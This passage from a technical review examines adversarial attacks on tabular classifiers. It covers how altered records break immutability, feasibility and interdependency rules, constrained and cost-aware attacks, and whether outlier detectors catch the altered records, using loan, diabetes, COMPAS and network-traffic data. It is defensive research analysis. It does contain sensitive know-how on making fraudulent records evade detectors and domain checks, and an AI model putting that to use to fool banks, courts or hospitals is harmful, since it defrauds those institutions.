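An altered record can score low on all four metrics and still describe a person who cannot exist. He et al. therefore also inspected altered records for immutability (some features must not change), feasibility (values must be possible) and feature interdependency (related features must agree). They treat a feature as immutable if nobody can change it, as with date of birth, or if changing it would be unethical, as with sex.

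For each data set, they listed the protected features, the acceptable values or the relationships between features, and then checked the altered records against the list. They checked immutability in Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, feasibility only in Diabetes, and interdependency only in COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants. They counted violations of immutability. For each of the other two properties, they published two example records but no counts.

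### Race, sex and marital status

DeepFool was the only attack that changed the features on the protected list. On Adult, it altered 6,513 records for each model:

| Model attacked | Race changed | Sex changed | Marital status changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 17 | 16 | 472 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 648 (9.95%) | 345 (5.3%) | 1,096 (16.8%) |

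Some records may appear in more than one column, so between 17% and 32% of the records altered to fool the multilayer perceptron had at least one of the three changes. The counts also leave out many changed categories. DeepFool changed an average of 4.74 features per record in this case, and Adult has only four numerical features, so on average at least 0.74 categorical features changed per record. Race, sex and marital status account for 0.32, so more than half of the changed categories were in features that He and colleagues did not protect, such as occupation.

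FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner never changed a protected feature, but He and colleagues warn against counting this in the attacks' favor, because they could not switch a one-hot category. FGSM's budget of 0.3, for example, is too small to complete a switch.

The zeros also depend on which features are counted as immutable. He and colleagues give age as an example when they define immutability, but leave it out when they count. Against the logistic regression on COMPAS, FGSM changed an average of 3.93 of the four numerical features, so it must have changed age in at least 93% of the records. Carlini-Wagner must have changed it in at least 80%. The list does include marital status, although people marry and divorce.

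Their ethical reason for treating sex and ethnic group as immutable is that a change in either should not decide a loan. This reason concerns fairness and does little to show whether anyone would notice the change. A clerk with the original application would see that the applicant's sex had changed, but a loan officer with only the altered version would see nothing unusual about it.

The counts for German Credit need checking because all 24 numbers in that table are identical to those for COMPAS, although German Credit supplied 200 altered records and COMPAS more than 1,400. One of the COMPAS rows matches the text, so the German Credit table is probably the copy. DeepFool did change categories in German Credit, because it altered six features per record on average when it attacked the multilayer perceptron and only five features are numerical, but which categories it changed is unknown.

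### An 80-year-old who becomes 18

Two COMPAS records illustrate feature interdependency. DeepFool altered both to fool the logistic regression:

| Feature | Case 285, original | Case 285, altered | Case 501, original | Case 501, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 18 | 83 | 18 |
| Prior offences | 0 | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Length of stay | 0 | 799 | 0 | 799 |
| Age category | Greater than 45 | Greater than 45 | Greater than 45 | Less than 25 |
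| Race | Caucasian | Native American | Hispanic | African-American |
| Predicted risk | Medium-low | High | Medium-low | High |

The altered case 285 contradicts itself because it gives an age of 18 and an age category of over 45. A person could spot this without seeing the original record, and so could a one-line automatic check. Case 501 would pass that check because its age category also changed, which He and colleagues attribute to coincidence. An 18-year-old with 38 prior offences would still surprise a court official, but the age check does not cover offences.

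Neither record is typical. He et al. chose them from the eight records, out of 1,408, in which DeepFool changed race. DeepFool gave both the same age, offences and length of stay, which are probably the lowest or highest values in the data. If so, the changes in offences and length of stay alone give an ℓ2 distance of √2, or 1.41, compared with DeepFool's average of 0.41 on this model. DeepFool probably overshoots against the logistic regression, which could also explain the extreme values.

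Less extreme attacks probably break the same rule more often. Ages in COMPAS run from 18 to at least 83, so a budget of 0.3 lets FGSM change an age by 19.5 years or more while the age category stays the same. The middle category covers ages 25 to 45, and a change of 19.5 years in either direction would move almost any age in it outside that range. A count of records whose age and category no longer match would be better evidence than two examples.

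The attack on case 285 also goes against the defendant's interest, because it changes the risk from medium-low to high. An enemy with access to the database might want this change.

### A patient whose glucose rises from 86 to 136

For feasibility, He and colleagues compared altered diabetes records with ranges from medical references. Case 19 is a 24-year-old whom the logistic regression correctly classified as not having diabetes. All three altered versions changed the answer:

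| Feature | Original | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | LowProFool | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 86 | 135.98 | 159.50 | 199.00 | Below 140 normal, 200 or more indicates diabetes |
| Blood pressure | 68 | 63.93 | 62.21 | 56.17 | Below 80 normal |
| Skin thickness (mm) | 28 | 29.18 | 30.24 | 32.57 | 16.1 to 31.1 |
| Insulin | 71 | 69.29 | 51.32 | 30.80 | 16 to 166 |
| Body mass index | 30.2 | 43.22 | 49.00 | 67.10 | 18.5 to 24.9 healthy, 40 or more severely obese |
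| Age | 24 | 24.32 | 32.69 | 41.74 | None |

Carlini-Wagner had the best average proximity, deviation and sensitivity of all the attacks on this model and data set, but it raised the patient's body mass index by 13 points. For someone 1.70 metres tall, that is a gain from 87 to 125 kilograms. If both columns are scaled from 0 to the upper limits used in LowProFool, glucose changes by 0.25 and body mass index by 0.19, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.32. A doctor who knew the patient would notice the weight gain regardless of the distance.

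A doctor who did not know the patient would see a very heavy 24-year-old with a glucose reading in the normal range, which is unusual but not impossible. The reference values don't distinguish unusual records from impossible ones, because they describe healthy people or mark the point at which a doctor makes a diagnosis. The patient's original body mass index of 30.2 is already outside the healthy range. The range for skin thickness is 23.6 ± 7.5 mm. If 7.5 is the standard deviation and the values follow a bell curve, about a third of people fall outside that range. A glucose reading above 200 is not an error either, because people with diabetes have such readings.

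He and colleagues call a body mass index of 67.10 unrealistic, but a real patient probably had it. LowProFool ended on exactly 67.10 and 199.00 in both of their example cases, which suggests that it stopped at the highest values in the data. A hospital that rejected every record outside the ranges they consider realistic would reject many of the sick people the model should find.

Age is easier to check. The three altered records list ages of 24.32, 32.69 and 41.74, so if the hospital stores age in whole years, a check for decimals would catch them all without any medical knowledge. An attacker could round the values, but He and colleagues set Carlini-Wagner to stop as soon as the model's prediction changed, so even rounding the body mass index from 43.22 to 43.2 might restore the original prediction.

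As with the 23-year-old patient, "diabetes" could be the right answer if the new values were real measurements. The attacks raised glucose and body mass index most because the model relies on them most, and both are risk factors for diabetes. LowProFool's glucose value is one unit below the diagnostic threshold.

The definition in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) handles this problem better than healthy ranges do. Under this definition, an altered record is consistent if its probability among records with the same true label is above a threshold. Whether case 19 is consistent depends on how often people without diabetes have a glucose value of 136 and a body mass index of 43. If many do, the label can stay "no" and the model has made a mistake. If almost everyone with such values has diabetes, the attack has probably changed the right answer too.

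The definition also covers impossible records, such as Mathov and colleagues' examples of a fractional number of children and a year of birth later than the year of death. The definition is hard to apply because most combinations of values are rare. Twelve features with ten equally likely values each produce a trillion possible records, so every genuine record has a tiny probability. Mathov and colleagues instead train a neural network to convert each record into a list of numbers that preserves the patterns between features, then search for small changes to that list. This makes the altered records more likely to be consistent, but the method does not guarantee it.

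### From rules to numbers

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) sort the rules into four kinds. Immutability lists the features the attacker cannot change. Boundaries give each feature a minimum and maximum value. Types state whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Relationships link features by arithmetic. Boundaries and types cover what He and colleagues call feasibility, and relationships cover what they call feature interdependency.

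An analyst can turn each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record breaks it. In a data set of web addresses, for example, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. If an attack produces a host name of 30 characters in an address of 25, the penalty could be 5. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, counts a record as valid only if every penalty is exactly zero.

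These penalties can also guide an attack. Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD) tries to increase the model's error minus the sum of the penalties, so a step that breaks a rule gains less. After each step, the attack repairs any feature that a rule determines completely. For example, if total debt must equal mortgage plus card debt, and the attack has set the mortgage to 8,000 and card debt to 2,000, it sets the total to 10,000.

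Simonetto and colleagues measure the outcome with robust accuracy, the share of records that the model still gets right under attack. They count an altered record that breaks a rule as a failed attack, which raises the model's robust accuracy. This is stricter than the success rate that He and colleagues use, which counts the 18-year-old "greater than 45" as a success.

Robust accuracy does not show why an attack failed. Suppose a model classifies 100 records correctly. Attack X fools it on 80 of them, but only 10 of those altered records obey the domain rules. Attack Y fools it on 12, and 10 of those obey the rules. If altered records that break the rules count as failed attacks, robust accuracy is 90% for both, although X would be far more dangerous to a bank that does not check the rules. Reporting the share of valid records next to the success rate would distinguish the two attacks.

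### When consistency needs more changes

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) defines a feasible record more strictly. Its models detect malicious network traffic from features that software calculates from raw logs, such as totals, averages and maximums. A record is feasible if some raw data would produce it.

Suppose a computer makes three connections of 100, 200 and 600 bytes. The features in its record are a count of 3, a total of 900, a minimum of 100, an average of 300 and a maximum of 600. An attack that lowers only the average to 90 creates an impossible record, because an average cannot be below the minimum. An attacker who adds a connection of 60 bytes changes the count to 4, the total to 960, the minimum to 60 and the average to 240. This record is possible, but it differs from the original in four of the five features.

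Chernikova and Oprea's attack, FENCE, accounts for families of features that must change together. In each round, it finds the feature with the strongest influence on the attacker's goal. If that feature belongs to a family, the attack changes one representative of the family and recalculates the others. If the record is then too far from the original, the attack halves the change until the record is within the limit. Finally, it converts the altered features back into raw data. Chernikova and Oprea report that adding 12 connections was enough to make a model classify malicious traffic as benign.

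Keeping a record consistent can worsen its scores on two of the four metrics, proximity and sparsity. If an attack raises a COMPAS defendant's age from 44 to 46 but leaves the age category unchanged, it changes one feature, and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.03. If it also updates the category, it changes two features, and the distance is 1.41. Both metrics give the better score to the contradictory record, even though an automatic check would catch it.

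### What a change costs

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is the wrong requirement for tabular data. For a fraud detector that sees a transaction's amount and the device that sent it, they question whether anyone could say if a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and a fraudster cares more about what the change costs.

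One approach replaces the distance limit with a cost function. The cost is zero only if nothing changes, and it can differ between an increase and a decrease. The function also works for categories. For example, the price of a phone can stand in for the distance between two devices. The attacker's utility is the gain from a successful attack minus its cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if the utility is high enough.

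If a suitable phone costs $300, a fraudster who buys it to push through a $200 transaction loses $100, but one who pushes through a $2,000 transaction gains $1,700. Someone who defends only against attacks that cost up to $250 would ignore both. In experiments on three data sets, Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treat all records as equally important can weaken a model against attackers who value some records more. Defences that account for the gains worked against both kinds of attacker.

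Kireev and colleagues suggest that the attacker could also estimate the probability of detection and subtract the expected loss. With a 10% chance of losing the $2,000, the utility falls from $1,700 to $1,500. None of the four metrics provides that probability. Without it, a cost function can assign the same cost to a subtle lie and a crude one, since writing a false income on a form is free whether the applicant adds 1,000 or 1,000,000.

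Kireev and colleagues do not require the true label to stay the same, because they treat any possible record that gets the attacker the desired decision at an affordable cost as a threat. This suits fraud detection, where a transaction remains fraudulent whatever its features, but it suits lending less well. An applicant who pays off a debt to get a loan has changed the record at a cost and reversed the model's decision, but is now a safer customer for the bank.

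### Learning the rules from data

Writing rules takes work, so researchers have tried to learn them. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (ICML 2026), Zhou, Yan and colleagues train ten sets of small neural networks to estimate which features depend on which others. When their attack, LCSA, changes a feature, it also updates the features that depend on it. For example, if income depends on age and the attack makes an applicant older, it raises the applicant's income to match before changing income any further.

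A structural violation score measures the plausibility of an altered record. For each numerical feature, the networks predict a value from the features it depends on. The score sums, over these numerical features, the squared difference between the actual and predicted values divided by twice the variance of the usual prediction errors. Each categorical feature adds a term that grows as its category becomes less likely.

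In the loan example, the score is half the squared deviation, and the average applicant scores 0. Change A scores 1.39, B 2.00, C 0.56 and D 5.00. For D, age is off by one standard deviation, which adds 0.5, and income is off by three times its usual error, which adds 4.5.

If all relationships are linear and all errors are normally distributed, the score always equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average. In that case, the score would be the same even if the networks wrongly assumed that age depends on income. The score adds information beyond deviation only when relationships are nonlinear or involve categories. The direction of dependence still affects how LCSA passes changes on.

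Zhou and colleagues accept an altered record if its score exceeds the original's by no more than a set amount, which in their main experiments is the median score of the training records. For three features that follow bell curves, the median is 1.18, so only C would pass. Because the limit rises with the original's score, an attacker who starts from an unusual record may make it even more unusual.

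Two tests check the altered records against known rules. The first uses artificial data for which Zhou and colleagues wrote the equations, for example that the second feature is twice the first plus a little noise. In one of these data sets, records altered by a gradient attack called CAPGD missed the equations by 1.59 on average, while those altered by LCSA missed by 0.14. LCSA fooled the model slightly less often, leaving its accuracy at 13.9%, compared with 8.3% under CAPGD.

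The second test uses real data sets with handwritten rules. The table gives the share of altered records that broke at least one rule and the share of LCSA's records that stayed within the learned limit. MOEVA is an attack that searches by trial and error.

| Data set | Handwritten rules | CAPGD | MOEVA | LCSA | LCSA within the learned limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, phishing addresses | 14 | 25.7% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 98.5% |
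| LCLD, consumer loans | 9 | 48.9% | 54.6% | 22.6% | 97.2% |
| WiDS, intensive care | 31 | 34.6% | 43.5% | 13.1% | 96.8% |
| CTU, network traffic | 360 | 65.7% | 69.2% | 51.5% | 99.1% |
| Malware | 7 | 18.7% | 23.4% | 7.5% | 96.2% |

LCSA broke fewer rules than the other attacks on every data set. The comparison puts CAPGD and MOEVA at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues checked the records before any final correction, and both attacks rely on handling the rules explicitly.

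The last two columns matter more for judging plausibility. On CTU, 99.1% of LCSA's records stayed within the learned limit, but half broke a rule an engineer had written. The two checks may apply to different stages of the attack, but a gap this wide suggests that a record can look statistically normal and still be impossible. This can happen because patterns in data are approximate, while a rule such as "the minimum is no greater than the average" must always hold.

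The rates are not comparable between data sets, because more rules mean more chances to break one. If the rules were independent, LCSA's rates would correspond to breaking each rule 0.2% of the time on CTU and 2.8% of the time on LCLD.

### How robust models look once rules apply

Simonetto and colleagues compared three gradient attacks on neural networks for tables. They allowed an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and attacked only the records that someone would have a reason to disguise or dispute, such as phishing addresses and rejected loans. CAPGD is their improved version of CPGD. It adjusts its step size as it goes and starts from a random point as well as from the original. The table shows robust accuracy for some of the models:

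| Data set | Model | No attack | LowProFool | CPGD | CAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| URL | STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 48.0% |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

When altered records must obey the domain rules, the models look almost perfectly robust to LowProFool. In the experiments by He and colleagues, which did not enforce such rules, the same attack succeeded on at least 72% of the Diabetes records. The studies used different data sets and models, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. However, under the same rules, CAPGD reduces RLN's accuracy on the loan data to nearly zero. Many valid records therefore fool this model, but the earlier attacks did not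 find them.

The result for CTU is misleading in the same way. None of the three attacks affected TabNet there, probably because it is difficult to follow a gradient while obeying 360 rules. Simonetto and colleagues then combined CAPGD with MOEVA, which needs no gradient. MOEVA randomly changes a population of altered records and selects those that come closest to fooling the model while obeying the rules. The combination lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 percentage points more than CAPGD alone. CAPGD left enough accuracy for such a drop only on CTU, so the combination must have reduced either TabNet's accuracy to zero or RLN's from 97.8% to 1.7%.

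In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, MOEVA left TabNet at 26.1% and RLN at 96.2% on the same data set. They also required altered records to stay within the learned limit, which probably explains part of the difference, though the search settings may also have differed. Each additional requirement makes a model look more robust, but how much of that robustness is real depends on whether an attacker must also meet the requirement. Attackers must keep within a limit on network packet size, for example, but a rule that income must fit age doesn't protect a bank that never checks this for its applicants.

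The distance limit may also prevent some changes to a record. Switching a one-hot category takes an ℓ2 distance of 1.41, so if Simonetto and colleagues measured distance on one-hot columns, their limit of 0.5 excluded every complete switch. The models could then be less robust than the table suggests against an applicant who selects a different housing category.

### Who writes the rules

Some rules need no judgement. In CTU, an attacker can add connections but cannot remove past ones, and a network packet holds at most 1,500 bytes. Rules about averages and totals follow from how the software calculates them. Chernikova and Oprea still have to define the feature families and how to update them for each application.

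Other rules depend on who the attacker might be. In LCLD, 19 of the 28 features are immutable because the lender, Lending Club, controls them. An applicant can lie about income but cannot edit the lender's assessment. An employee of the lender could edit it, so that attacker would require a different list of immutable features. The boundaries in LCLD are the lowest and highest values in the training data, so a record with an income slightly above any in that data is treated as impossible.

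Kireev and colleagues expect attackers to know their own costs, while the defender needs only a lower bound on them. If a bank's model withstands attackers who pay $50 for a change, it also withstands those who pay $100 for the same change. The bank has no such guarantee if it overestimates the cost.

When rules are learned from data, whoever selects the data and the threshold decides which rules apply. Zhou and colleagues keep the strongest 10% of the dependencies that each set of networks finds, and they note that methods for extracting explicit rules find only a few with high confidence. A rare but legitimate combination of values can fail the check either way, as with the patient whose body mass index is 67.1.

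None of this work draws its rules from the people who read the records. Simonetto and colleagues note that manual checks by human operators can stop attacks on critical systems, but that nobody had tested the existing measures of imperceptibility against human assessments or compared the measures with each other. The rules can show that an 18-year-old does not belong in the category "greater than 45", but whether a court official would query an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences depends on the official's judgement.

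## Whether outlier detectors flag the altered records

An outlier detector learns from genuine records which values and combinations are usual, so nobody has to write rules such as "age must match the age category". It scores each new record by how unusual it is and flags those above a threshold. Like the loan officer, it has no access to the original record. Unlike the officer, it compares each application with thousands of earlier ones, but it doesn't take into account what the values mean.

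The Mahalanobis distance from the average is a simple detector of this kind, but it works best when the records form a single bell-shaped cloud. Tabular data, however, are often skewed, clustered or a mixture of numbers and categories.

### How detectors judge a record

Suppose a bank has 100 customers, ten of each age from 20 to 24 and ten of each age from 68 to 72. The average age is 46 and the standard deviation is 24. An attack produces a record with an age of 45:

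| Measure | Altered record, age 45 | Genuine customer, age 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the average | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Customers within five years of this age | 0 | 50 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest customer | 21 years | 1 year |
| Local outlier factor | 21 | 1 |

The altered record is more ordinary than any genuine customer by Mahalanobis distance, but it is an obvious outlier on the other three measures. The count of customers within five years is a crude density estimate, and a nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the tenth-nearest customer.

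The local outlier factor (LOF) divides the average local density of a record's nearest neighbours by the record's own local density. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) defines local density as 1 divided by a record's average distance to its nearest neighbours. The 45-year-old is 21 years from the nearest customers, who are about a year from their own nearest neighbours, so the factor is about 21.

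An isolation forest builds many trees. For each tree, it picks a feature at random, cuts its range at a random point and repeats this on each side until every record is alone. A record that ends up alone after few cuts counts as an outlier. In the bank's data, two cuts isolate the 45-year-old in 72% of trees, whereas separating one student from the other 49 takes many more cuts.

A Mahalanobis cut-off makes a different error on skewed data. Suppose stays in custody last 100 days on average and follow an exponential distribution, with many short stays and a few long ones. The standard deviation is then also 100 days. About 1.8% of genuine stays are more than three standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.13% for a bell curve, so a cut-off at that distance flags too many of them. An impossible stay of −50 days is only 1.5 standard deviations away and passes. A detector that measures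 the share of records beyond each value would catch it, because no genuine stay is that low.

Categorical features cause problems for every method that relies on distance. An altered record with 0.7 in the "own" column and 0.3 in the "rent" column is 0.42 away from a genuine homeowner by ℓ2 distance, while a genuine tenant is 1.41 away. A nearest-neighbour detector may therefore rate the impossible customer as closer to the homeowner than the tenant is. An isolation forest could separate the value 0.3 from the zeros and ones with two cuts in that column, but it rarely picks that column in a table with 105 columns.

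Some detectors examine each feature separately. A histogram-based one would pass the defendant of 18 in the category "greater than 45", since both values are common. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the classical detectors as each turning "a different geometric notion" of unusualness into a score. No single notion works best everywhere. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) compares detectors on data sets with known anomalies, and the leader among three classical ones changes with the data (higher is better):

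| Data set | Nearest neighbours | LOF | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| annthyroid | 68.1 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
| cardiotocography | 57.4 | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| aloi | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.8 |

*ICLAD* (2026) finds that newer detectors based on neural networks do not consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data, so using a newer detector does not settle whether an altered record is an outlier. A record that passes one detector may therefore fail another.

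### Altering records in a compressed space

Direct attacks such as FGSM change the columns of a record and often break the patterns between them. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network with an encoder that compresses a record into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds a record from the list. The "manifold" in the title is the region where genuine records lie.

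Their attack searches for a small change to the compressed list, rather than to the columns, that makes the rebuilt record fool the model. The decoder has learned from genuine records, so the hope is that its output will resemble one. It has a clear advantage with categories because it always picks a single valid one, never a fractional value such as 0.3 for "tenant".

He and his colleagues tested the attack on six data sets (Adult, Phishing, PenDigits, German Credit, Electricity and Covertype) and three models (a multilayer perceptron, TabTransformer and a soft decision tree, whose branches are gradual). They compared it with FGSM and PGD applied to the columns, and with PGD-VAE and DeltaZ, two image attacks they adapted to the compressed space.

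The outlier detector used the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the training data, calculated in the compressed space. This space has only 8 or 16 dimensions, so the covariance matrix is easier to estimate. With 16 dimensions, the matrix has 136 distinct entries, compared with 5,565 for the 105 columns of the one-hot encoded Adult dataset. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, criticise the use of this distance when there are too few observations for the number of dimensions.

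The main results were:

- The new attack succeeded on more than 95% of records in several combinations of data set and model. Its outlier rates were lower and varied less than those of FGSM and PGD, which on some data sets produced nothing but outliers.
- On Electricity and PenDigits, however, FGSM and PGD had outlier rates of about 0%, so the new attack could not improve on them there.
- DeltaZ had the lowest outlier rates, 0% to 6.3%, but it works only with two classes and fooled TabTransformer on just 3.8% of Adult records.
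- All the VAE attacks did poorly on German Credit, whose 1,000 records are too few to train the network well.

Part of the gap comes from the settings. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.5, which He and colleagues describe as half of each feature's range, while their own attack searched for the smallest successful change. A smaller budget would probably have lowered both the outlier rates and the success rates of the direct attacks.

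### Combining success with staying in distribution

An attack that leaves every record unchanged produces few outliers, and one that wrecks every record fools the model easily. He and colleagues therefore combine the two rates in the in-distribution success rate (IDSR):

IDSR = attack success rate × (1 − outlier rate)

An attack with a success rate of 80% and an outlier rate of 10% has an IDSR of 72%. FGSM and PGD often had an IDSR of 0% despite high success rates. The new attack had the best or second-best IDSR in every combination.

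The IDSR multiplies the share of altered records that fool the model by the share that pass the outlier test. This is better than the harmonic mean in the Imperceptibility Score, because a bad result on either part lowers the product. But the product equals the share of records that do both only if the two are unrelated. Suppose 50 of 100 altered records fool the model and 50 are outliers. The IDSR is 25%, but the true share could be anywhere from 0%, if the outliers are exactly the records that fooled the model, to 50%, if they are exactly the records that didn't. Successful changes tend to be larger, so the IDSR probably overstates how many records get past both the model and the detector. Counting the records that meet both conditions would give the true share without extra experiments.

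The outlier test also contains a slip, at least as printed. The 5% cut-off from the chi-squared distribution applies to the squared distance, but the formula compares it with the distance itself:

| Dimensions of the compressed space | Correct cut-off for the distance | Cut-off as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| 16 | 5.1 | 26.3 |

Under the printed rule, the test would flag a record only if it lay at least four or five times as far out as the correct cutoff, so almost no genuine record would fail. That could explain the rates of about 0% on Electricity and PenDigits, which both have eight dimensions. DeltaZ's highest rate, 6.3%, is near the 5% that the correct rule would give for genuine records, so the software may have used the correct rule.

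### What happens to proximity and sparsity

He and colleagues report the size of their changes mainly as distances in the compressed space, which a clerk comparing two versions of a form could not interpret. On the Adult dataset, doubling the weight given to fooling the model raised the attack's success rate from 52% to 67% and the average compressed distance from 0.45 to 0.85.

Sparsity is the number of altered columns. Against the multilayer perceptron on Adult, the attack changed 4.66 of the 12 features on average, close to DeepFool's 4.74 in the 2024 study. So although the attack's records fit the data better, a clerk who compares the versions line by line would find about as many changes.

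Three attempts to reduce this number mostly failed:

- A smooth approximation of the feature count, added as a penalty, left the average between 4.65 and 4.88.
- A search that undid changes one by one helped in only one combination of data set and model.
- A penalty on the total size of the changes lowered the ℓ1 distance from 4.45 to 2.55, but the average count only fell to 4.55, and the success rate fell from 51% to 29%.

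He and colleagues conclude that the VAE already keeps changes sparse. A simpler explanation is that the decoder almost never reproduces a numerical value exactly. The Adult dataset has four numerical features, so about four features change even if the attack does nothing, and no penalty on the attack can remove those changes.

The rebuilding errors are larger on other data sets. On German Credit, the decoder restored only 74% of the categories correctly, so the average record has about three of its 11 categorical features wrong before the attack starts. An applicant's housing or job may change because the decoder restored it incorrectly. Altered German Credit records can look ordinary and still be easy to tell from the originals.

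### When the detector resembles the generator

The outlier test for the new attack uses the same VAE that generated the records. The attack also keeps its change to the compressed list small, which limits in advance the distance that the test measures. As printed, the formula tests the compressed list rather than the record decoded from it, although a bank would receive only the record.

Compression can also hide what is wrong with a record. In the loan example, change D makes the applicant ten years older but 10,000 poorer. Suppose a network compresses age and income into their sum, with both measured in standard deviations. This is the best single summary, because the two usually rise together. For D the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for the average applicant, so the distance falls from 3.16 to 0. The sum discards the difference between age and income, which hardly varies among genuine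 applicants. A VAE is more flexible than a sum but also has to discard something, which is another possible reason why FGSM and PGD produced no outliers on two data sets.

One remedy is to look at what the compression lost. *VAE outlier detection for income prediction*, from the software company Seldon, trains a VAE on normal census records and flags any record that the VAE rebuilds badly. It would flag D, because the VAE would rebuild D as an applicant of average age and income. But the detector is unreliable on records that a similar VAE produced, because it can usually rebuild them well.

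He and colleagues trained their VAE to keep the classes apart in the compressed space, and their attack is designed to find the smallest change that crosses the model's boundary. An altered record may well therefore end up in the gap between two clusters, like the 45-year-old, and still have a low Mahalanobis distance. A plot in the paper shows the altered records overlapping almost perfectly with the originals, which counts against this. But the plot uses t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can draw an isolated point at the edge of a cluster. LOF or a nearest-neighbour distance, calculated on the rebuilt records, would be a better test.

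### How often detectors flag genuine records

As in the benchmark, He and colleagues give no outlier rate for unaltered records to compare with. *CatBack* (2025) shows how far such rates can differ. It concerns a different attack, in which somebody plants altered rows in the training data, but it includes results for the clean rows:

| Data set | Clean rows | Flagged by isolation forest | Flagged by DBSCAN |
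|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 25,528 | 2.0% | 55.6% |
| Covertype | 455,513 | 2.0% | 13.8% |

DBSCAN groups records that have many close neighbours and treats the rest as outliers. On the census data, it flagged more than half of the genuine records, so an outlier rate of 56% for altered records would not be evidence of a difference. The identical 2.0% for the isolation forest probably comes from a setting, because users can choose what share of rows the software flags.

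The isolation forest flagged none of the planted rows. If 2% of the rows were planted, as the settings suggest, flagging rows at random would have caught about ten of the 521 planted in the census data. The detector must have scored the planted rows as more ordinary than the average genuine row.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when altered records are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, ten of them altered, and its detector flags half of the altered ones and 5% of the rest. It flags five altered applications and about 500 genuine ones. Whether staff notice the five altered applications depends on how carefully they review everything the detector flagged.

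A fair test would use several detectors unrelated to the attack and set each one to flag the same share of genuine records, say 5%. It would then report the share each detector flags among the altered records that fooled the model. A share near 5% would mean that the detector does no better than chance.

### Ordinary for which class?

In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024; journal version 2026), Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues propose anomaly detection as an external check on altered records. They consider expert checks impractical because someone would have to examine every record. They compare seven attacks on four tree-based models, using three data sets that cover intensive care, hateful Twitter users and video transmission quality. They favour autoencoders and isolation forests as detectors, but warn that an isolation forest may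 miss subtle inconsistencies in a record.

The main idea is to compare a record only with genuine records of the class that the model predicts. Suppose approved loan applicants have an average debt ratio of 20%, rejected ones 40%, and each group has a standard deviation of 4 points. An attack lowers a rejected applicant's ratio to 30%, and the model approves the loan. If the groups are equally large, 30% is the average of all applicants, so the record's Mahalanobis distance from that average is zero. Among approved applicants, it is 2.5 standard deviations above the average and looks suspicious.

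If the attack lowers the ratio to 20% instead, the record passes this check too. The detector cannot distinguish a false ratio from one that fell because the applicant paid off debt, and in the second case approval may be the right decision.

The same doubt applies to the attacks in the compressed space. DeltaZ flips the signs of the compressed numbers, assuming that the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero. If the average is zero, flipping every sign leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so low outlier rates are to be expected even though the record has moved into the other class's region. On PenDigits, which contains pen strokes of handwritten digits, a change that moves a 4 among the 9s may have turned it into a 9. He and colleagues do not check whether the original label still fits.

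A low outlier rate does not rule out impossible records. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, some network traffic records looked statistically normal but broke a written rule.

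## What people notice in altered images

An outlier detector is at best a substitute for human judgment. With images, researchers have asked people directly, but the best-known studies seem to contradict each other. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found that no norm matches what people notice, and neither does SSIM, a score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also rejected the norms but considered established measures of image fidelity, including SSIM, a solid substitute. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, reported a correlation of 0.94 between people's answers and LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to the two images.

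The participants answered different questions about changes of very different sizes. In an earlier study, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) had instead asked participants what the altered image showed.

| Study | Participants | Question | Images | Original in view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | 399 online | What does this show? | Digits and photographs, about 30 pixels wide | No |
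| Sen and colleagues | 42 online, after excluding 26 | When does the change become visible? | 3 photographs, 299 pixels wide | Yes, by going back to it |
| Fezza and colleagues | 18 in a laboratory | How visible or annoying is the damage? | 360 versions of 12 photographs | Yes, side by side |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Online, about 14,000 answers | Are these two the same or different? | 2,800 pairs of photographs | For one second |

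### Small changes that alter what the image shows

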